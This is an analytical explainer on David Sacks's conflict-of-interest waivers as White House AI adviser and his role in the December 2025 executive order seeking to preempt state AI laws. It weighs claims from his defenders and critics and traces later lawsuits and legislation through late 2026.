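Sacks also said on All-In that OGE officials were "the ones who concluded that I did not have any conflicts". Allyn (2025) played the clip on NPR in *Trump's AI adviser faces questions over use of position*. Sacks's claim overstates what is known, because the White House made the final decision on the waivers and he would not have needed them if he had had no conflicting interests.

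Hoffman made the narrower claim that OGE had determined Sacks should sell investments in some types of AI companies but not others. His lawyers similarly wrote that he had "complied with all steps" that OGE found necessary. Both statements may well be true, but no one can confirm them unless OGE's advice to the White House is public.

His last argument was that the job had "cost me a lot of money", because he had sold hundreds of millions of dollars of promising investments. This is plausible, and it is a good answer to anyone who thinks he took the job to get rich, but it is less useful on conflicts of interest, which depend on what he kept. An official who gives up gains on some investments still has a financial reason to favor policies that raise the value of the rest.

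### Did Sacks sue the Times?

Sacks does not appear to have sued. AMBCrypto's *‘Nothing burger’* reported that he "sued the publisher for defamation", and TBPN Digest also described him as suing, but both seem to have confused hiring lawyers with filing a case. Law360's *White House Crypto Czar Hired Clare Locke Amid NYT Probe* reports only that he hired Clare Locke to combat the investigation. Sacks said he hired the firm to send a warning letter, according to TheWrap's *Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff Slams NYT Over David Sacks Article*.

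The letter did prepare for a lawsuit by warning that continuing with the story would show "reckless disregard for the truth", which is part of the standard American public officials must meet to win a libel case. New York and California both give people one year to sue for libel, so the deadline for this article was 30 November 2026.

Protos' *David Sacks sends silly legal threat to the New York Times* mocked the lawyers for telling the paper to "abandon" the article instead of asking for a retraction. This criticism overlooks that the letter refers to claims the Times "intends to publish", and a newspaper can't retract an article it hasn't published.

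The Times stood by the story. A spokesperson told The Block that "our reporters do not have an agenda" and that they publish what they can confirm after checking it with the people involved.

### Sacks's defenders and the dispute over the waivers

The White House also stood by Sacks in public, and Huston called his insights "an invaluable asset". Some officials seem to have been less sure in private. In September 2026, six months after Sacks left the post, the Wall Street Journal reported that White House officials had "privately researched" whether he could profit personally from blocking regulation. Kaloi (2026) summarized the report in *Wall Street Journal Reports Officials Researched David Sacks* but did not say what the officials found.

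Leading figures in the industry were more enthusiastic about Sacks. Sam Altman of OpenAI posted "I am grateful we have him", according to a profile on LexisNexis. Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce and an old friend of Sacks, called the Times article "almost strategic sabotage" and warned that America's rivals were "studying David's every move". In his post, Benioff defended Sacks's value to the country but did not dispute any of the reporters' findings about Sacks's holdings.

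Other supporters made a better argument, which TBPN Digest summarized as a question about how to govern technical fields. People who understand AI well have often worked or invested in it, so a government that refused anyone with financial ties would lose much of that expertise. An investor who had to sell hundreds of private stakes at a discount might also turn the job down. Congress evidently accepted some of this reasoning when it created the special government employee category and allowed waivers.

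Kathleen Clark, the law professor who called Sacks's waivers a "sham", objected to how much they allowed. She told Allyn that the AI waiver was "basically carte blanche" to influence policy in ways that could have an enormous effect on Sacks's finances. She also made a comparison with a pardon in advance, which is less persuasive because every waiver permits something the statute would otherwise forbid. She told Michigan Public that the waivers were "aimed at enabling Sacks to profit", a motive that the documents alone can't prove.

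Her criticism of the waivers' breadth is stronger. The government might want an adviser with expertise from investing in AI, but that expertise is not a reason for him to keep the investments while he advises, since Sacks knew as much about AI after selling his stake in xAI as before. The difficulty of selling private stakes is a better reason for letting him keep some of them, but the White House could still have published what they were worth.

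## How much influence did Sacks have over the effort to block state AI laws?

Sacks had a lot of influence over how the White House tried to block state AI laws, but much less over whether it succeeded. Trump gave him a formal role in nearly every step of the December 2025 executive order. But Congress rejected preemption twice in 2025, and no court appears to have struck down a state AI law as a result of the order.

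### Two defeats in Congress

There is little public evidence of what Sacks did to promote the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which the Senate removed from the budget bill by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July 2025. Trump made no direct public statement on the moratorium at the time, according to IAPP's *Renewed push to preempt US state AI laws gains steam*, although Republican senator Ted Cruz referred to Trump's support.

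In November, Republican lawmakers planned to add a moratorium to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. This time Trump openly backed a federal standard in a social media post, FedScoop reported. Congress left preemption out of the bill despite what Axios' *AI+ Government* (2025) called "intense pressure" from Trump, the White House and the tech industry.

Steve Bannon, who blamed Sacks for both defeats, told Axios that Sacks now "completely misleads the President on preemption". Bannon's criticism is weak evidence that Sacks ran the effort, because Bannon supports Trump and had a reason to blame the adviser instead of the president.

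### The leaked draft and the signed order

The evidence of Sacks's role is much better for the executive order. A draft leaked on 19 November, while the defense bill was still under discussion. According to a summary cited in Axios' *White House floats executive order to rein in state AI laws* (2025), the draft involved Sacks in most of the work it required of agencies. In *David Sacks tried to kill state AI laws*, a tech policy adviser close to the White House told Nguyen that "power grab" was too strong a term but that the draft was "definitely a consolidation" of Sacks's power.

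Trump was due to sign the draft that Friday but held back after an outcry from Democrats and from populists in his own party. He signed a revised version on 11 December. Nguyen wrote that every agency head carrying out the draft would have had to consult Sacks, which is a slight exaggeration, since the draft named him in five of its seven main tasks. The signed text, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), names him in six, so his formal role grew after the outcry.

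| Task | Sacks's role in the draft | Sacks's role in the signed order |
|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits against states (Justice Department) | Consulted, with three other advisers | Same |
| List of "onerous" state laws (Commerce Department) | Consulted, with three other advisers | Same |
| Limits on broadband money (Commerce Department) | None | None |
| Conditions on other grants (all agencies) | None | Only adviser consulted |
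| Reporting standard for AI models (Federal Communications Commission) | Only adviser consulted | Same |
| Statement on AI and deception (Federal Trade Commission) | Only adviser consulted | Same |
| Proposal for a federal law | Co-author, with the head of legislative affairs | Co-author, with the president's science adviser |

Agencies that have to consult Sacks don't have to follow his advice, but he has many chances to shape the result as the only outside adviser on three tasks and co-author on a fourth. Nguyen also noted that the draft left out agencies with technical expertise in AI, such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The signed order doesn't mention them either.

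The order threatened two kinds of funding. States with "onerous" AI laws would lose access to "non-deployment" funds from BEAD, a federal program to expand internet access. These funds are the money not needed for building networks. About $20 billion in BEAD money was on hold in June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026). Agencies also had to work out whether they could deny discretionary grants, whose recipients they choose, to states with conflicting AI laws, unless the states agreed not to enforce those laws during the grant period. Nguyen described the draft as threatening any federal funding, including highway money, but the grant provision in both the draft and the final order covered only discretionary grants.

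The draft order had no exemptions. Under the signed order, the proposal for a federal law could not override state laws on child safety, data center infrastructure or a state's own use of AI. These exemptions apply only to that proposal, so the Justice Department could still sue over a state's child safety law, and the Commerce Department could still list the law as onerous.

Trump also dropped the draft's criticism of California's AI transparency law, which left Colorado's law against "algorithmic discrimination" as the only state law named. Another deleted passage blamed state laws on "a fear-based regulatory capture strategy", in which companies use safety rules to shut out competitors. Sacks made a similar accusation in 2026 against AI companies that wanted a slowdown, according to *Innovation Council's directors include execs at David Sacks' VC firm* (Hashim, 2026). This might suggest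 that he contributed to the draft, but critics of AI regulation often use the phrase "regulatory capture".

### Why can't an order cancel a state law?

The US Constitution puts federal law above state law, but an executive order is only an instruction from the president to the executive branch, so Colorado's attorney general, who doesn't work for Trump, can keep enforcing Colorado law. The law firm Crowell & Moring explained this to clients in *Executive Order Tries to Thwart “Onerous” AI State Regulation* (2025), and added that state laws would probably stay in effect while the government was suing over them. Public Citizen's *Legal Analysis of Leaked Draft AI Preemption Executive Order* reached the same conclusion about the draft. Sacks didn't claim otherwise, and described the signed order as "a statement of principles and a set of tools".

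Each of these tools depends on some other legal authority. In a lawsuit, the government has to persuade a judge that a state law violates the Constitution or conflicts with existing federal law. The Institute for Law & AI expected the government to argue that state AI laws interfere with trade between states more than the Constitution allows. A federal agency can override state law only if Congress has given it that power, and Crowell & Moring noted that courts are more reluctant to find that a regulation preempts state law than that a statute does.

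Threatening to withhold money may deter states even if withholding it turns out to be illegal. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, told Nguyen that the order might mainly have "a chilling effect on state legislation". A state might win its money back in court, but that could take years, and legislators might prefer to drop the bill.

### Sacks's case for one national standard

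Sacks and the White House argued that fifty sets of rules would burden AI companies, especially start-ups, and could help China overtake the United States. When Trump signed the order, he said that companies could not get "50 different approvals from 50 different states". According to *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* (Basu, 2026), Sacks helped build Trump's AI policy on the premise that China, not catastrophic risk from AI, was the overriding threat.

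The argument about start-ups is the strongest of these. If checking a product against one state's AI law costs $20,000 in legal fees, checking it against twenty different laws would cost $400,000. That amount would be negligible for Google but could be a tenth of a young company's funding.

However, some of the laws in dispute have little to do with start-ups, and states often copy each other. New York's RAISE Act, for example, was written for companies that build the most powerful models. Axios reported in December 2025 that Governor Kathy Hochul wanted to replace its text with a nearly verbatim copy of California's law. If both states required almost the same safety report, a company could do most of the work once.

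The argument about China is plausible, but it applies to any rule that slows American companies down, including a federal one, so it supports light regulation more than a single standard. The moratorium would have blocked state laws for ten years even if Congress passed nothing to replace them. The December order was better in this respect because it at least called for a federal law.

Many of the order's critics were Republicans. Governors Ron DeSantis of Florida and Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas had spoken out against a moratorium, and several Republican states were writing their own AI laws. Axios reported that some conservatives saw the White House's approach as a giveaway to AI companies at the expense of states' rights. Populists sent the White House two alternative drafts in the week of the signing, without success. Sacks seems to have had more influence inside the White House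 than the populists did, although Trump had already publicly backed a federal standard.

### Would his own investments gain?

Some of Sacks's holdings would probably gain from fewer state rules, but he had already sold his stakes in xAI, Meta and Amazon. Those companies are the most obvious winners because California's law and New York's bill target the developers of the most powerful models.

Colorado's law was more relevant to the investments Sacks kept. According to the Justice Department (2026), the law set disclosure, reporting and prevention requirements for AI used in services such as mortgage lending, student admissions and hiring. Sacks had 449 AI-related investments, mostly in software, so he very likely had a stake in some companies that sell such tools. Those companies would save money if the law no longer applied.

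The effect on other holdings would be small or unclear. The Revolving Door Project lists the AI coding company Replit among Craft's investments, and Replit might benefit a little from simpler rules. State AI laws matter much less to Anduril, which sells mainly to the military, or to BitGo. Resemble.AI sells both artificial voices and tools to detect them, so a strict state law on deepfakes could hurt or help it.

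The whole industry would share any gain, including thousands of other investors, so it is less likely that Sacks designed the policy around his own portfolio. He would still have a financial interest in it. If preemption made AI start-ups 1% more valuable and Craft held $500 million of them, its stakes would gain $5 million, of which the partners together might receive about $1 million.

The conflict-of-interest statute covers government work on a "particular matter", and it is debatable whether the order was one. State AI laws affect employers, banks, schools and hospitals as well as AI developers, so the order as a whole may be too broad to qualify. A federal reporting standard for AI models is narrower and would probably qualify, because it focuses on one industry. Sacks would have needed his AI waiver to work on it.

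Lawsuits are the most sensitive part of the effort because they involve specific parties, and Sacks's crypto waiver did not cover such matters. If his AI waiver had the same limit, he would have had to stay out of any case with a direct and predictable effect on a company in which he held a stake. The Justice Department first joined a lawsuit against a state AI law four weeks after he left his post, although he could have advised on possible targets before then.

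Sacks may simply have believed in light regulation. Hashim wrote in 2026 that he had "long been one of the most vocal opponents of AI regulation", though this doesn't establish what he thought before he took office. Optimism about AI could also explain both his views and his investments, because people who are optimistic about a technology tend to invest in it and oppose limits on it. He kept arguing for light regulation after leaving the job, but this doesn't settle the question because he still had his firm.

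### Utah and the March framework

In early 2026 the White House opposed HB 286, a bill from Republican representative Doug Fiefia in Utah's Republican-controlled legislature. The bill resembled the California transparency law that Sacks had criticized. The White House sent a one-line letter calling HB 286 "an unfixable bill that goes against the Administration's AI Agenda".

It is unclear whether Sacks wrote or requested the letter, but the bill's supporters held him responsible. Axios' *Utah billboards call out David Sacks over AI bill* reported that a local advocacy group, the Child First Policy Center, spent a few thousand dollars on digital billboards in Salt Lake City telling Sacks to "stay away from our AI transparency bills". Melissa McKay, the center's policy director, objected to pressure from "an unelected Silicon Valley adviser". A White House official replied that the administration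 "has never told a State that it cannot enact child safety protections". That may be literally true, since the letter opposed the bill without forbidding it, but a legislator could reasonably have felt pressure to drop the bill.

On 20 March the White House published the proposal for a federal law that Trump had told Sacks and the science adviser to write. Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) described the four-page framework as "more a list of priorities than a concrete, prescriptive plan". The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, called it "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems". Sacks had more formal control over this proposal than over any other part of the order, and it left nearly all the difficult drafting to Congress.

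### After the White House job

Sacks left his post as AI czar, which he held as a special government employee, on 26 March 2026, but continued to advise Trump as co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* called him a "top Trump adviser on AI" that September. Outside members of such councils are often special government employees too, so leaving the czar post did not necessarily free him from the ethics rules.

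Perhaps the best evidence of his continuing influence comes from federal policy. In May, Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed the White House enough that officials considered reviewing the most advanced models before release. According to Basu, Trump weakened a plan for 90-day reviews after Sacks and industry leaders warned that three months was too long. Others objected too, so it is hard to tell how much difference Sacks made. A White House spokesperson told Basu that Trump listens to "a variety of opinions".

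Sacks also backed Innovation Council Action, a political group that launched in late March. Fox News' *New pro-AI group backed by Trump allies plans $100M midterm spending push* reported that it planned to spend more than $100 million supporting candidates who favored deregulation. But Transformer's *What’s happened to MAGA’s $100m AI push?* found no record of any spending by June, and a related political action committee had closed in April.

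In November, Hashim reported that two of the group's three directors were Mark Woolway, Craft's president, and Brian Murray, its chief operating officer. Craft replied that it was "not a donor or involved in the group" and that its employees could serve on nonprofit boards in a personal capacity. Craft may not have funded the group, but two of its most senior people help run an organization that campaigns for the policies Sacks promoted in government. The filing doesn't show that Sacks directs the group, and it dates from after he left the czar post.

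### Where the order stands in December 2026

The administration has been slow to carry out the order. The Justice Department set up its AI Litigation Task Force on time, in a 9 January memo reported by S&P Global. The Commerce Department was supposed to publish its list of onerous state laws by 11 March but had not done so by late April. This also held up the reporting standard, because the Federal Communications Commission's deadline depends on the list. States were still waiting for rules on the broadband money at the end of September, according to *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (Keith, 2026).

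The first court case was in Colorado, where xAI sued over the state's AI law on 9 April and the Justice Department moved to join on 24 April. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) quoted a supportive post by Sacks, who said that AI models should not have to "alter truthful output". The department argued that the law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, partly because it exempted algorithms meant to increase diversity. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* noted that the department's press statement did not mention the task force, but said the intervention "could well be" a product of the order.

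No court ruled on the law. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reported that a judge paused enforcement on 27 April at the joint request of xAI, the Justice Department and Colorado. Governor Jared Polis signed a weaker replacement on 14 May. This was close to what the White House wanted, and it fits Bullock's prediction that pressure might work without a court victory. But the joint request had already mentioned that legislators might replace the law, so federal pressure was probably not the only reason for the replacement.

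The Federal Trade Commission proposed its policy statement on 1 July, almost four months late, and suggested in it that federal law could override a law like Colorado's. Sequeira (2026) pointed out in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that Colorado had already repealed that law. EPIC responded that the commission has no authority to preempt state law. In August the Justice Department sided with xAI again, this time against Minnesota's ban on AI tools that create fake nude images, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026).

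Congress has not passed a preemption law. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would have overridden some state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Their FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still protect minors and regulate businesses that use AI.

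Democrats will control both chambers from January, according to Smith's *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026), and the bill is already changing. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State* (2026) reported that Trahan now wants a federal minimum, which would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in place. Companies could then still face different rules in different states, which Sacks had wanted to prevent.
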